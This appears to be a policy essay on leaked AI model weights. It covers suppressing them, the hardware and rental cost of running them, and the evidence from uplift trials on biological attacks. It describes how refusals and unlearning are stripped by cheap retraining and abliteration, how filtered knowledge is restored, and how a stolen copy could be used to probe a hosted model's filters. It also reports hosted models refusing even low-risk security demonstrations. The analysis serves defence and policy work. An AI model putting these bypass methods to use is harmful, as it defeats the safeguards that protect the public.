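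The same approach would work less well against model weights. Cobalt Strike has to keep communicating with the machines it has infected, so each attack exposes an address that somebody can report. A model that answers questions about growing a virus can run on a computer with no internet connection. If a model attacks a network, defenders can see the attack but usually can't tell which copy of which model is behind it, or even that a model is involved.

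How quickly a server is removed also matters. Removing one after a week can disrupt a ransomware operation that needs it for longer. But a small group might get all the answers it needs from a capable model within that week, and it would still have them after the server was closed.

Fortra also had a clear legal claim, because anyone using Cobalt Strike without a licence breaks its terms. The developer of stolen weights could bring a similar claim, though it is less certain that copyright covers weights. A developer that published its weights under a permissive licence would have no such claim against people who kept them.

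Leaked weights should be easier to suppress than Cobalt Strike in one respect, because the most capable models need hardware that few people own, while Cobalt Strike runs on a cheap rented server.

### Running a model with 2.8 trillion weights

Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, is among the largest open-weight models. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, confirms that the model has 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, the weights should fill 1.4 terabytes, but the files come to about 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some weights more precisely. A computer running the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

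A single large server can hold all this. AMD describes running K3 on one machine with eight of its MI355X chips, which together have about 2.5 terabytes of fast memory. vLLM's set-up guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), also gives a recipe for two servers with Nvidia's older H200 chips. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight chips in one server hold about 1.1 terabytes, which is too little, while the sixteen chips in two servers hold about 2.3 terabytes.

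Many groups can afford to rent the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that rented four H200s in September 2026, when the provider's on-demand rate for four was $18.37 an hour. The consultancy paid half that, $9.19 an hour, on terms that let the provider take the chips back at any moment. At the on-demand rate, sixteen would cost about $73 an hour, $1,760 a day or $53,000 for a 30-day month, before any extra charge for a fast link between the servers. Small orders of newer chips are getting cheaper. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November 2026, and that Elon Musk saw the falls in orders of fewer than about 5,000 chips.

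So a university, a medium-sized company or a ransomware gang could run a leaked model of this size for months, and a person with some savings could run it for a few days. Any of them would also need the skill to set it up. The consultancy, which already built software with AI, took five attempts to get a much smaller DeepSeek model running stably.

People with less money might accept a slower machine. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. All the blocks must be in memory, because any of them may be needed next, but the processor reads only a small part of the weights for each token. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, by a Hugging Face user, therefore proposes keeping the model in the ordinary memory of an old two-processor server, with a graphics chip to help.

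A rough calculation suggests that this could work. The 16 experts make up 1.8% of the total, or about 25 gigabytes, which must be read for each token. Such a server can read at most about 410 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could produce no more than about 16 tokens a second, and probably far fewer. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second on sixteen of Nvidia's best chips without its main speed-up. An old server would be fast enough for one patient person asking about laboratory work, but too slow for a company with many customers or a large team of AI agents attacking networks.

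A good home laptop can hold a model with 8 billion weights, which fills 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight, but K3 is 350 times as large. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models and copies had between 3 and 8 billion weights, so their makers seem to choose sizes that ordinary machines can run. Such small models trail the best ones by up to a year on Epoch AI's figures, so people with only a home computer would have to wait about that long for the abilities of a large leaked model.

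People who lack the hardware to run a model can also use a copy that somebody else runs. By October 2026, 26 companies were selling access to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Established companies would presumably refuse to host stolen weights, but less careful ones might agree to. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed and has no robust identity checks. The company says it serves security teams who need to imitate attackers.

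A service like this makes a leaked model easier to use and control. Customers don't need their own chips, but the company running the service can see their requests, and a court can order it to hand over records or shut down. The Cobalt Strike campaign is a good guide to what would happen to such services because, like Cobalt Strike servers, they have to be reachable over the internet.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and the police

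Besides deleting a leaked model when its owner complains, hosting sites could share hashes of the leaked weights and block exact copies on upload. They could also compare the weights themselves to catch altered versions, since removing a model's refusals leaves most of its weights close to their original values. These measures would keep a leaked model off the sites most people use, but not off torrents.

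Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are one candidate because they can check who their customers are, but they can't easily tell which customers have a leaked model. When even a call-centre consultancy rents four H200s, an order for sixteen will not attract attention. They could look for known weights on their machines, but this would mean inspecting the private data of every honest customer, and a thief could encrypt the files or change their format.

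Identity checks would be more useful for tracing an attacker afterwards, though they might also deter people who do not know how to rent under a false name. The checks would have to apply in most countries with large data centres, because customers can rent chips abroad, as Moonshot may have done in Thailand.

The police are used to getting evidence from service providers. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that most documented criminal use of AI has involved hosted models. It wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. Clearer powers would help once the police have a suspect, because they could then search the suspect's machines for the model and the record of its use. Those powers would not find the suspect for the police, which Anthropic's monitoring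 did in its biological cases.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), an essay on American policy, illustrates how hard that first step can be. In 2023 the authorities found an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, with thousands of vials of biological material, and learned of possible connections to Las Vegas. But police and the FBI did not raid a connected laboratory in a Las Vegas house until January 2026, after a separate tip. A computer running a leaked model is much easier to hide than a laboratory with several refrigerators and freezers. The essay concludes that there is "no recourse once the weights are out". That is right about copies on private machines, but too strong for download sites and commercial services, where courts and companies can still act.

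### Whom suppression stops

Suppression mainly stops people who depend on others to supply or run the model. Some would use it if Ollama offered it but would not search for a torrent, and others have neither the chips nor the skill to run a large model themselves. Suppression also stops law-abiding companies and universities, including some that would have used the model for defence. It would slow down a criminal gang with money and technical staff, which might have to keep moving its servers, but it would barely affect a state with its own data centres.

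How much suppression reduces the danger depends on how the model changes what unskilled people can do. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to use a leaked model for a biological attack. Ten are skilled, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each year. Suppression stops the other 990 but not these ten.

| Yearly chance of success for each of the 990 | Expected successes a year without suppression | With suppression | Reduction |
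|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.011 | 0.010 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.109 | 0.010 | 91% |

In the top row, keeping the model from 99% of the people who want it removes only 9% of the risk, because nearly all of the danger comes from the ten. In the bottom row, the same measures remove 91% of the risk, because the model helps novices so much that they account for most of the danger. Imperfect suppression is therefore most valuable against the models that give unskilled people the most help, provided those models are still too large for such people to run at home.

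## Whether dangerous abilities can be kept out of the weights

The states and well-funded gangs that suppression hinders least would gain much less from a leaked copy if the weights held no dangerous ability and nobody could cheaply restore one. The leak would be permanent but far less harmful. Developers can try to achieve this by training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, training it to forget dangerous material, or never teaching it that material.

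### Refusing and forgetting

In refusal training, the developer shows a finished model many harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests. The model's knowledge of the subject stays in the weights, so someone who has them can make the model use that knowledge again without teaching it anything new.

Safety training is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites early work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. It also cites an early finding by Qi and colleagues that further training weakens refusals even when the text is harmless, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers can weaken its refusals by accident. The *Financial Times* later removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under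 ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

RAND got a similar result when it tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in an October 2026 interview that the models' abilities were quite comparable to those of leading models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable groups could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards. She would like safeguards that resist tampering, but said it is unclear whether anyone will ever be able to build them.

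Some researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) presents a defence against abliteration, the refusal-removal technique used to make thousands of the altered models on Hugging Face. The defence makes abliteration harder, but the paper reports remaining weaknesses and calls it "not a complete safety guarantee".

A more ambitious approach is unlearning, in which the developer alters the finished weights so that the model can no longer use what it knows about a subject. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal calculations but ordinary text leaves them unchanged.

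Unlearning has not been much more durable than refusal training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone even the best methods of both kinds within dozens of training steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after processing a small batch of text.) Developers of defences often report that a model withstood thousands of examples or more, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The few methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

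### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the third approach, removing dangerous material from the training text. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models. Their approach drew on work by Jain and colleagues, who had found that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If that is right, it is much easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to remove it later.

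The team chose a set of biological topics related to weapons, including the genetic engineering of viruses. Knowledge of these topics served as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, though it is not dangerous in itself. A program searched every training document for telltale terms, which another AI model had collected from about 24,000 documents on the topics. Roughly 92% of the training documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then screen the rest and filter some out. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

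In the strictest version, the team skipped the second check and dropped every document the first one had flagged. That removed 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. They then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The standard multiple-choice test for these topics can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should give 25%. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on it.

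The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the same topics. They compared the filtered models with models trained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking.

| What the testers did | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked multiple-choice questions | Knew less than an unprotected model | Did slightly worse still |
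| Trained it further on ordinary encyclopedia text | Stayed ignorant | Soon recovered the knowledge |
| Trained it on 305 million tokens about the topics | Resisted throughout | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
| Supplied a scientific summary containing the answer | Answered well | Mostly failed to answer |
| Retrained it and supplied the summary | Answered well | Answered well |

The team tested the filtered models on common sense, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 53 subjects outside the filtered area, and found no loss of ability. The tests might have missed a loss, because the filter also discarded many harmless documents. AISI reports that Anthropic also found filtering reduced harmful abilities and kept useful ones.

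The main weakness of filtering, shown in the fourth row of the table, is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular summary but would struggle with otherwise, and the filtered models used the summaries well. A leaked filtered model could therefore help somebody who connected it to a search engine or gave it a stack of papers. Combining filtering with circuit breaking blocked this until the testers also retrained the model, after which every defence failed.

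O'Brien and colleagues think a search tool adds only limited danger, because the person could search without the model. They underrate the help a beginner might get from having the model explain a paper. On the other hand, human experts search their own subject better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. If so, a model without knowledge of a subject would be a worse assistant, even with a search engine, than a model with that knowledge. Casper and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested this directly in large models.

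The team also taught the models false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This did not help much, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that even false text taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

### The price of putting knowledge back

Ten thousand steps is far more than a few dozen, but it is still cheap. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or about $156 at the on-demand rental rate of September 2026. The filtered models withstood the attack, so breaking them must cost more, but nobody knows how much more. A group with $15,000 could train for about a hundred times as long if it could find enough suitable text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding the text would be, or whether any resistance of this kind can be a meaningful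 barrier.

Filtering also can't cost an attacker more than training an equally good model that has the missing knowledge from the start. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so at the same speed, training the whole model again would cost about $280,000. If training costs keep halving every six and a half months, as they did in the figures from Pilz and colleagues, the cost would fall to about $22,000 in two years.

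For a leading model, the limit is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the attacker needs to replace the model's knowledge of only one subject, so may spend far less. The same attack on a model with 100 times as many weights would take roughly 100 times the computation and cost about $16,000. The actual cost could be lower, because larger models usually learn more from each example, or higher, if the missing knowledge is harder to fit into a model that has already learned so much.

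The best evidence on the effect of model size comes from protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ChatGPT learns from text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers filtered the training data of such models, then retrained them on the excluded material and measured the resources needed to recover the lost ability. Larger models required more. That is encouraging, but the resources needed may still be small, and the result may not carry over to models that learn from human writing.

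Other work on biological models is less encouraging. Some developers, including those of Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA, left out data on dangerous pathogens. Researchers from several universities and organisations built BioRiskEval, a set of tests, to check whether such gaps last. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how they trained the model further and also examined its internal calculations directly. Scale, an AI company that took part, says harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

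These results need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effects of filtering last when it removes a whole scientific field, but not when it removes a narrow topic. A model trained on data about thousands of viruses can probably infer a good deal about the few that were left out. Removing the whole field would give better protection but make the model less useful to vaccine developers.

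Developers may also be able to change the weights so that retraining works less well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, describes a method called weight locking for models trained on DNA. It makes common forms of retraining less effective at recovering restricted virology abilities, without changing the model's initial behaviour. Like the defence against abliteration, it makes the attacker's work harder but not impossible.

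### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Filtering suits knowledge that consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. Much of what a model would need to know about a dangerous virus is like this, and a chatbot can write letters, explain photosynthesis and mark homework without it. A model can be rude without knowing rare facts, and O'Brien and colleagues think this difference is why their filter worked when attempts to filter out rude or toxic text had given weaker results.

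Hacking has no such boundary between harmful and useful skill. A model that can find a flaw in a customer's program, so that the customer can repair it, can find the same flaw in a stranger's. Removing that ability would also remove much of the model's programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for. The developer could filter manuals for attackers out of the training data, but a good programmer can work out many of the methods by understanding how software fails. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skill.

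Models also learn some of the skill through practice rather than reading. In the later stages of training, when Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking skill emerged, developers have a model attempt large numbers of programming problems and reward successful attempts. Filtering the training documents can't keep out a skill learned this way, because the model doesn't get it from documents.

The same difficulty shows in how hosted models refuse. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 security tasks. Five of the seven hosted models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw, including 157 lower-risk requests for a demonstration, which defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real. The developers would presumably have drawn a finer line if they could, since needless refusals annoy customers. Of the three open-weight models, GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks, a DeepSeek model refused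 five and a Xiaomi model refused ten, so an attacker who downloaded one would have had few refusals to remove.

Biology is only relatively easy to filter. Wallace and colleagues found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss did little, which suggests the details of the filter matter. A more capable model may also be able to use the harmless biology left in its training data to work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Tests on a model with 6.9 billion weights cannot settle it, because the model is too weak to do much reasoning of that kind.

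### Keeping the knowledge in a separate part

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everybody, including researchers with a good reason to want it. In 2026, Anthropic and the company AE Studio worked on modular training, which aims to confine what a model learns about a dangerous subject to a separate part of the weights. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the model, or attach it only for vetted customers.

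Whether a modular design helps after a leak depends on which files the thief takes. If the developer stores the complete model on the servers that answer customers, a thief who copies it gets everything, and the design gives no protection. If the developer keeps the dangerous part on a separate, better guarded system, a thief who copies only the main model gets something closer to a filtered one. How close depends on whether any of the dangerous knowledge has ended up in the rest of the weights, and on how easily the thief can retrain what is missing. Developers would have to test both the way O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models.

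O'Brien and colleagues point to a simpler arrangement that makes use of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information supplied to it. A developer could keep sensitive biology in a database and let the model consult it only when serving a trusted customer. If only the weights leaked, the thief would not have the database. The thief could build a substitute from published papers, but that would take expertise, and papers leave out much of what specialists know.

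### Why a stolen hosted model may be worse

A developer that plans to publish a model has a reason to filter its training data or withhold the model, because anyone will be able to alter it after release. If the developer plans to host the model instead, it can leave the dangerous knowledge in and rely on filters, account checks and monitoring to control who uses it. Keeping the knowledge is often good for business. Anthropic, for instance, could not offer its models' strongest biological abilities to vetted customers if it had filtered them out.

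A thief could run a stolen model without most of these protections. For example, someone who stole Fable 5 could run it without the filter that Anthropic added after the June 2026 bypass. Because Fable 5 was the same model as the less restricted Mythos 5, the thief would probably also gain abilities that the public could not use.

A stolen copy could weaken the protections on the original service. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar hosted ones, because nobody limits or watches their experiments. With a leaked copy, they could experiment on the same model that the service runs, then try what worked on the service. The developer could change its filters in response, but the attackers would have studied the model as closely as the developer had.

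Models can be tampered with even while they stay on their developer's servers. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model through a controlled service, and Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a model's protections. The company can notice this and close the account, or stop offering retraining. These measures don't stop someone who has stolen the weights, so the only protection left is whatever the developer built into them.

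This gives developers a reason to filter the training data of hosted models as well, in case the weights are stolen. Filtering also removes abilities that honest customers find useful, so a company confident in its security may decide against it. A model that nobody expected to leak may then be the one with the most dangerous knowledge in its weights.

### Who tests for tampering

Developers can test how much of a dangerous ability an attacker could restore by trying to restore it themselves. In AISI's view, the two most important measures for open-weight models are filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model so that they can retrain it.

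Few developers report running such tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for harm as a test before release. In a broader review for RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of published weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all of the first four practices, and most met none of those four.

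DeepSeek's tests without filters are a step forward, but tests that also involved retraining would reveal more, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters and retrain it.

Even thorough tests can only show that particular attacks failed. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks could probably extract more from their filtered models than their own did, and outsiders have often found defences weaker than their inventors thought. Passing a test should therefore count for more when an independent team has tried to break the model with a budget similar to that of the attackers who worry the developer.

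The developer of a hosted model could run the same tests to learn what a thief would gain. It could then use the results to decide how much to spend on guarding the weights and, before training the next model, whether to keep some of the knowledge out of it.

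## What a leaked model adds to a biological attack

Tampering tests show a developer which abilities a thief could restore, but not how much those abilities would help someone make and use a biological weapon. Researchers have tried to measure that help since 2023 with planning exercises, written tests and laboratory trials. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies tested different people and models on different parts of the work.

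### From an intention to an attack

A biological attack has several stages, and failure at any of them usually ends the attempt. RAND (2026) described the obstacles as technical, operational and motivational when it announced a strategy for defending against such attacks. The strategy's lead author said AI is lowering all of them.

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | How far researchers have tested models' help |
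|---|---|---|
| Intention | Decide on mass harm and stick to the decision | Hardly at all |
| Planning | Settle on an approach that could work | Several studies of written plans |
| Acquisition | Get materials, equipment and a place to work | A few small trials with written plans |
| Laboratory work | Make the agent and correct mistakes along the way | Written tests, and trials with harmless stand-ins |
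| Release | Expose many people | Very little in public |

Few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out a biological attack. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, a series of letters mailed in 2001, killed five people. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism.

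This record is less reassuring if a model makes many more people capable of an attack. Suppose one adult in 10 million, or about 550 people worldwide, would attack if they could, and one adult in 1,000 has the skill. If skill and intention are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is about 0.55. A model that raised the skilled share to one in 100 would raise that number to about 5.5, without changing anybody's motives.

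An attacker also needs operational skill, such as the ability to plan a release, on top of laboratory skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon and killed 14 people with it in Tokyo in 1995, but it could have killed far more if it had planned the release better. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test gpt-oss, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well than the laboratory work.

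### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The main reason to doubt that a model could make a novice dangerous is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the classic case for its importance in 1995, after interviewing nuclear weapons designers who relied on judgement they had picked up by working beside older colleagues. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies inside the American bomb project, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the project, but both countries still needed years to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers retired without training successors, the skill could be lost even if the documents survived. By this reasoning, a leaked model would give a novice very good written information but not the skill that comes from working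 with experienced colleagues.

In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that people can put into words much of the supposedly tacit knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and that AI models now do so. They asked three models from 2024 to guide a user through making a virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. One of the three was Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. However, they assessed only what the models wrote, and no novice tried to follow it in a laboratory.

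SecureBio and its partners built a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, to measure the practical knowledge that laboratory colleagues usually pass on in conversation. Its questions describe a failed experiment and ask for the most likely cause. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. So models can pick up at least some of this knowledge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes diagnosing a failed experiment as an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. The test measures that skill on paper, after someone else has noticed and described the problem.

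In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating all of this as one barrier. They and their SecureBio colleagues have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each kind of skill.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
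| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they note that 7,500 students enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. But these students have teachers and proper laboratories. The times in the table are expert estimates rather than measurements. If the estimates are right, a model matters most for the skills in the last two rows, because a determined person can learn the others in a few months without one.

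### Early attempts to measure uplift

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT asked whether releasing model weights would give many people access to "pandemic agents". Participants in a hackathon posed as attackers and put plainly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version mostly refused, but the version whose refusals the organisers had removed gave some participants nearly all the key information about obtaining a dangerous virus. The exercise was good evidence that removing refusals changes what a model will say. But no group worked with the internet alone, so it was poor evidence of uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a search engine provides.

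RAND's 2024 red-team study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) compared plans for a biological attack made with and without a language model. It put 36 people into teams of three and gave them seven weeks to plan an attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two models. Experts rated how workable the plans were. They found serious flaws in every group's plans and no statistically significant difference between the groups. With only a dozen plans, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. The models also dated from 2023 and often refused to help, which a leaked copy with its refusals removed would not do.

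OpenAI ran a larger comparison in January 2024 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern gives some reason to think that people who already know the subject benefit more from a model.

### The trial with 153 novices

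By early 2025, o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) article by a co-author of the trial described below. Nobody knew whether that would help a beginner in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience.

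Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

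| Result | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

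After the trial had ended, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also got further, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

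The trial showed no sign that a model's help compounds across the several steps an attacker has to complete. The same analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing the whole core sequence, slightly lower than the 1.42 for a typical single task. If a model instead multiplied the chance of success at each of five independent stages by 1.42, the chance of getting through all five would rise almost sixfold (1.42^5 ≈ 5.8).

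Over half of the beginners in the internet group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher or a model, which fits the view that basic skills are a weak barrier. Fewer than 7% completed all the core tasks, which suggests that the rest of the work is harder than Jia and colleagues' shortest estimates imply. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

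Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would have to manage all this alone and in secret. But the attacker might also have more than the trial's eight weeks, better models or some training, which would make the work easier than it was for the participants.

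### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people read the result as proof that tacit knowledge protects the world. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND staff, tested that interpretation against participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first decide, working entirely at a computer, which of the supplied pieces to join and how.

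Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. According to their notebooks, 27 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the 29, 12 completed the task, or 41%. The original count put the success rate at 21% because it included 56 people as having asked for the right materials, though many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct. That count made nearly all the failures seem to have happened at the laboratory bench.

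If all 60 had started with a correct plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have done the hands-on work more carefully. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice on this decision and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which matters for beginners who don't know what to ask.

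Better advice would not have removed every obstacle, since 17 of the 29 participants with a workable plan still failed. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The model group had received only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of them never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", and a beginner has few ways to spot such errors.

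### Large gains at the computer

Models help beginners much more when the whole task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems related to biosecurity. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 could program and had studied science or engineering, and most of them did one long task, either with or without a model. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

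Across all the tests, models raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe this odds ratio as 4.16 times the accuracy.

| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
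| Knowledge of human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A programming task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A virology design problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22.2%. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. On many tests the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were adding mistakes or ignoring good advice.

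The last row of the table is the one exception. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models gave no advantage there because everybody received the scientific paper explaining the method, so nobody had to find it. This is weak evidence, since some models refused to help and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the explanation is right, much of the gain in the other rows came from models finding and selecting information, which a good teacher or an experienced colleague could also do.

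The two trials used models from the same period but tested different stages of the work. Together they suggest that a mid-2025 model made novices much better at answering questions about biology and perhaps slightly better at laboratory work. Neither trial included trained biologists working in a laboratory. In early 2026, Anthropic gave 33 biologists with doctorates a written exercise about a catastrophic biological scenario. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, those with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but no plan was fully workable.

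Trained people may matter more than novices. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio's Götting expects that the first person to attack with a model's help would already have been almost capable of it and needed only a little help. A trial of novices cannot detect how much a model helps someone like that.

### Whether the internet and other models already suffice

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the control group could use the public internet, including scientific papers, and still answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. This is evidence against the simplest form of an argument that people who hold the marginal view often make, that a leaked model can add little in biology because books and the internet already contain the information. Information that a specialist could find within an hour is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to search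 for or which of two conflicting papers to believe.

The argument is stronger for lab work, where the internet group did about as well as the group with models, and videos helped more than any chatbot. But those models gave bad advice at an important step, so the result may not hold for better ones.

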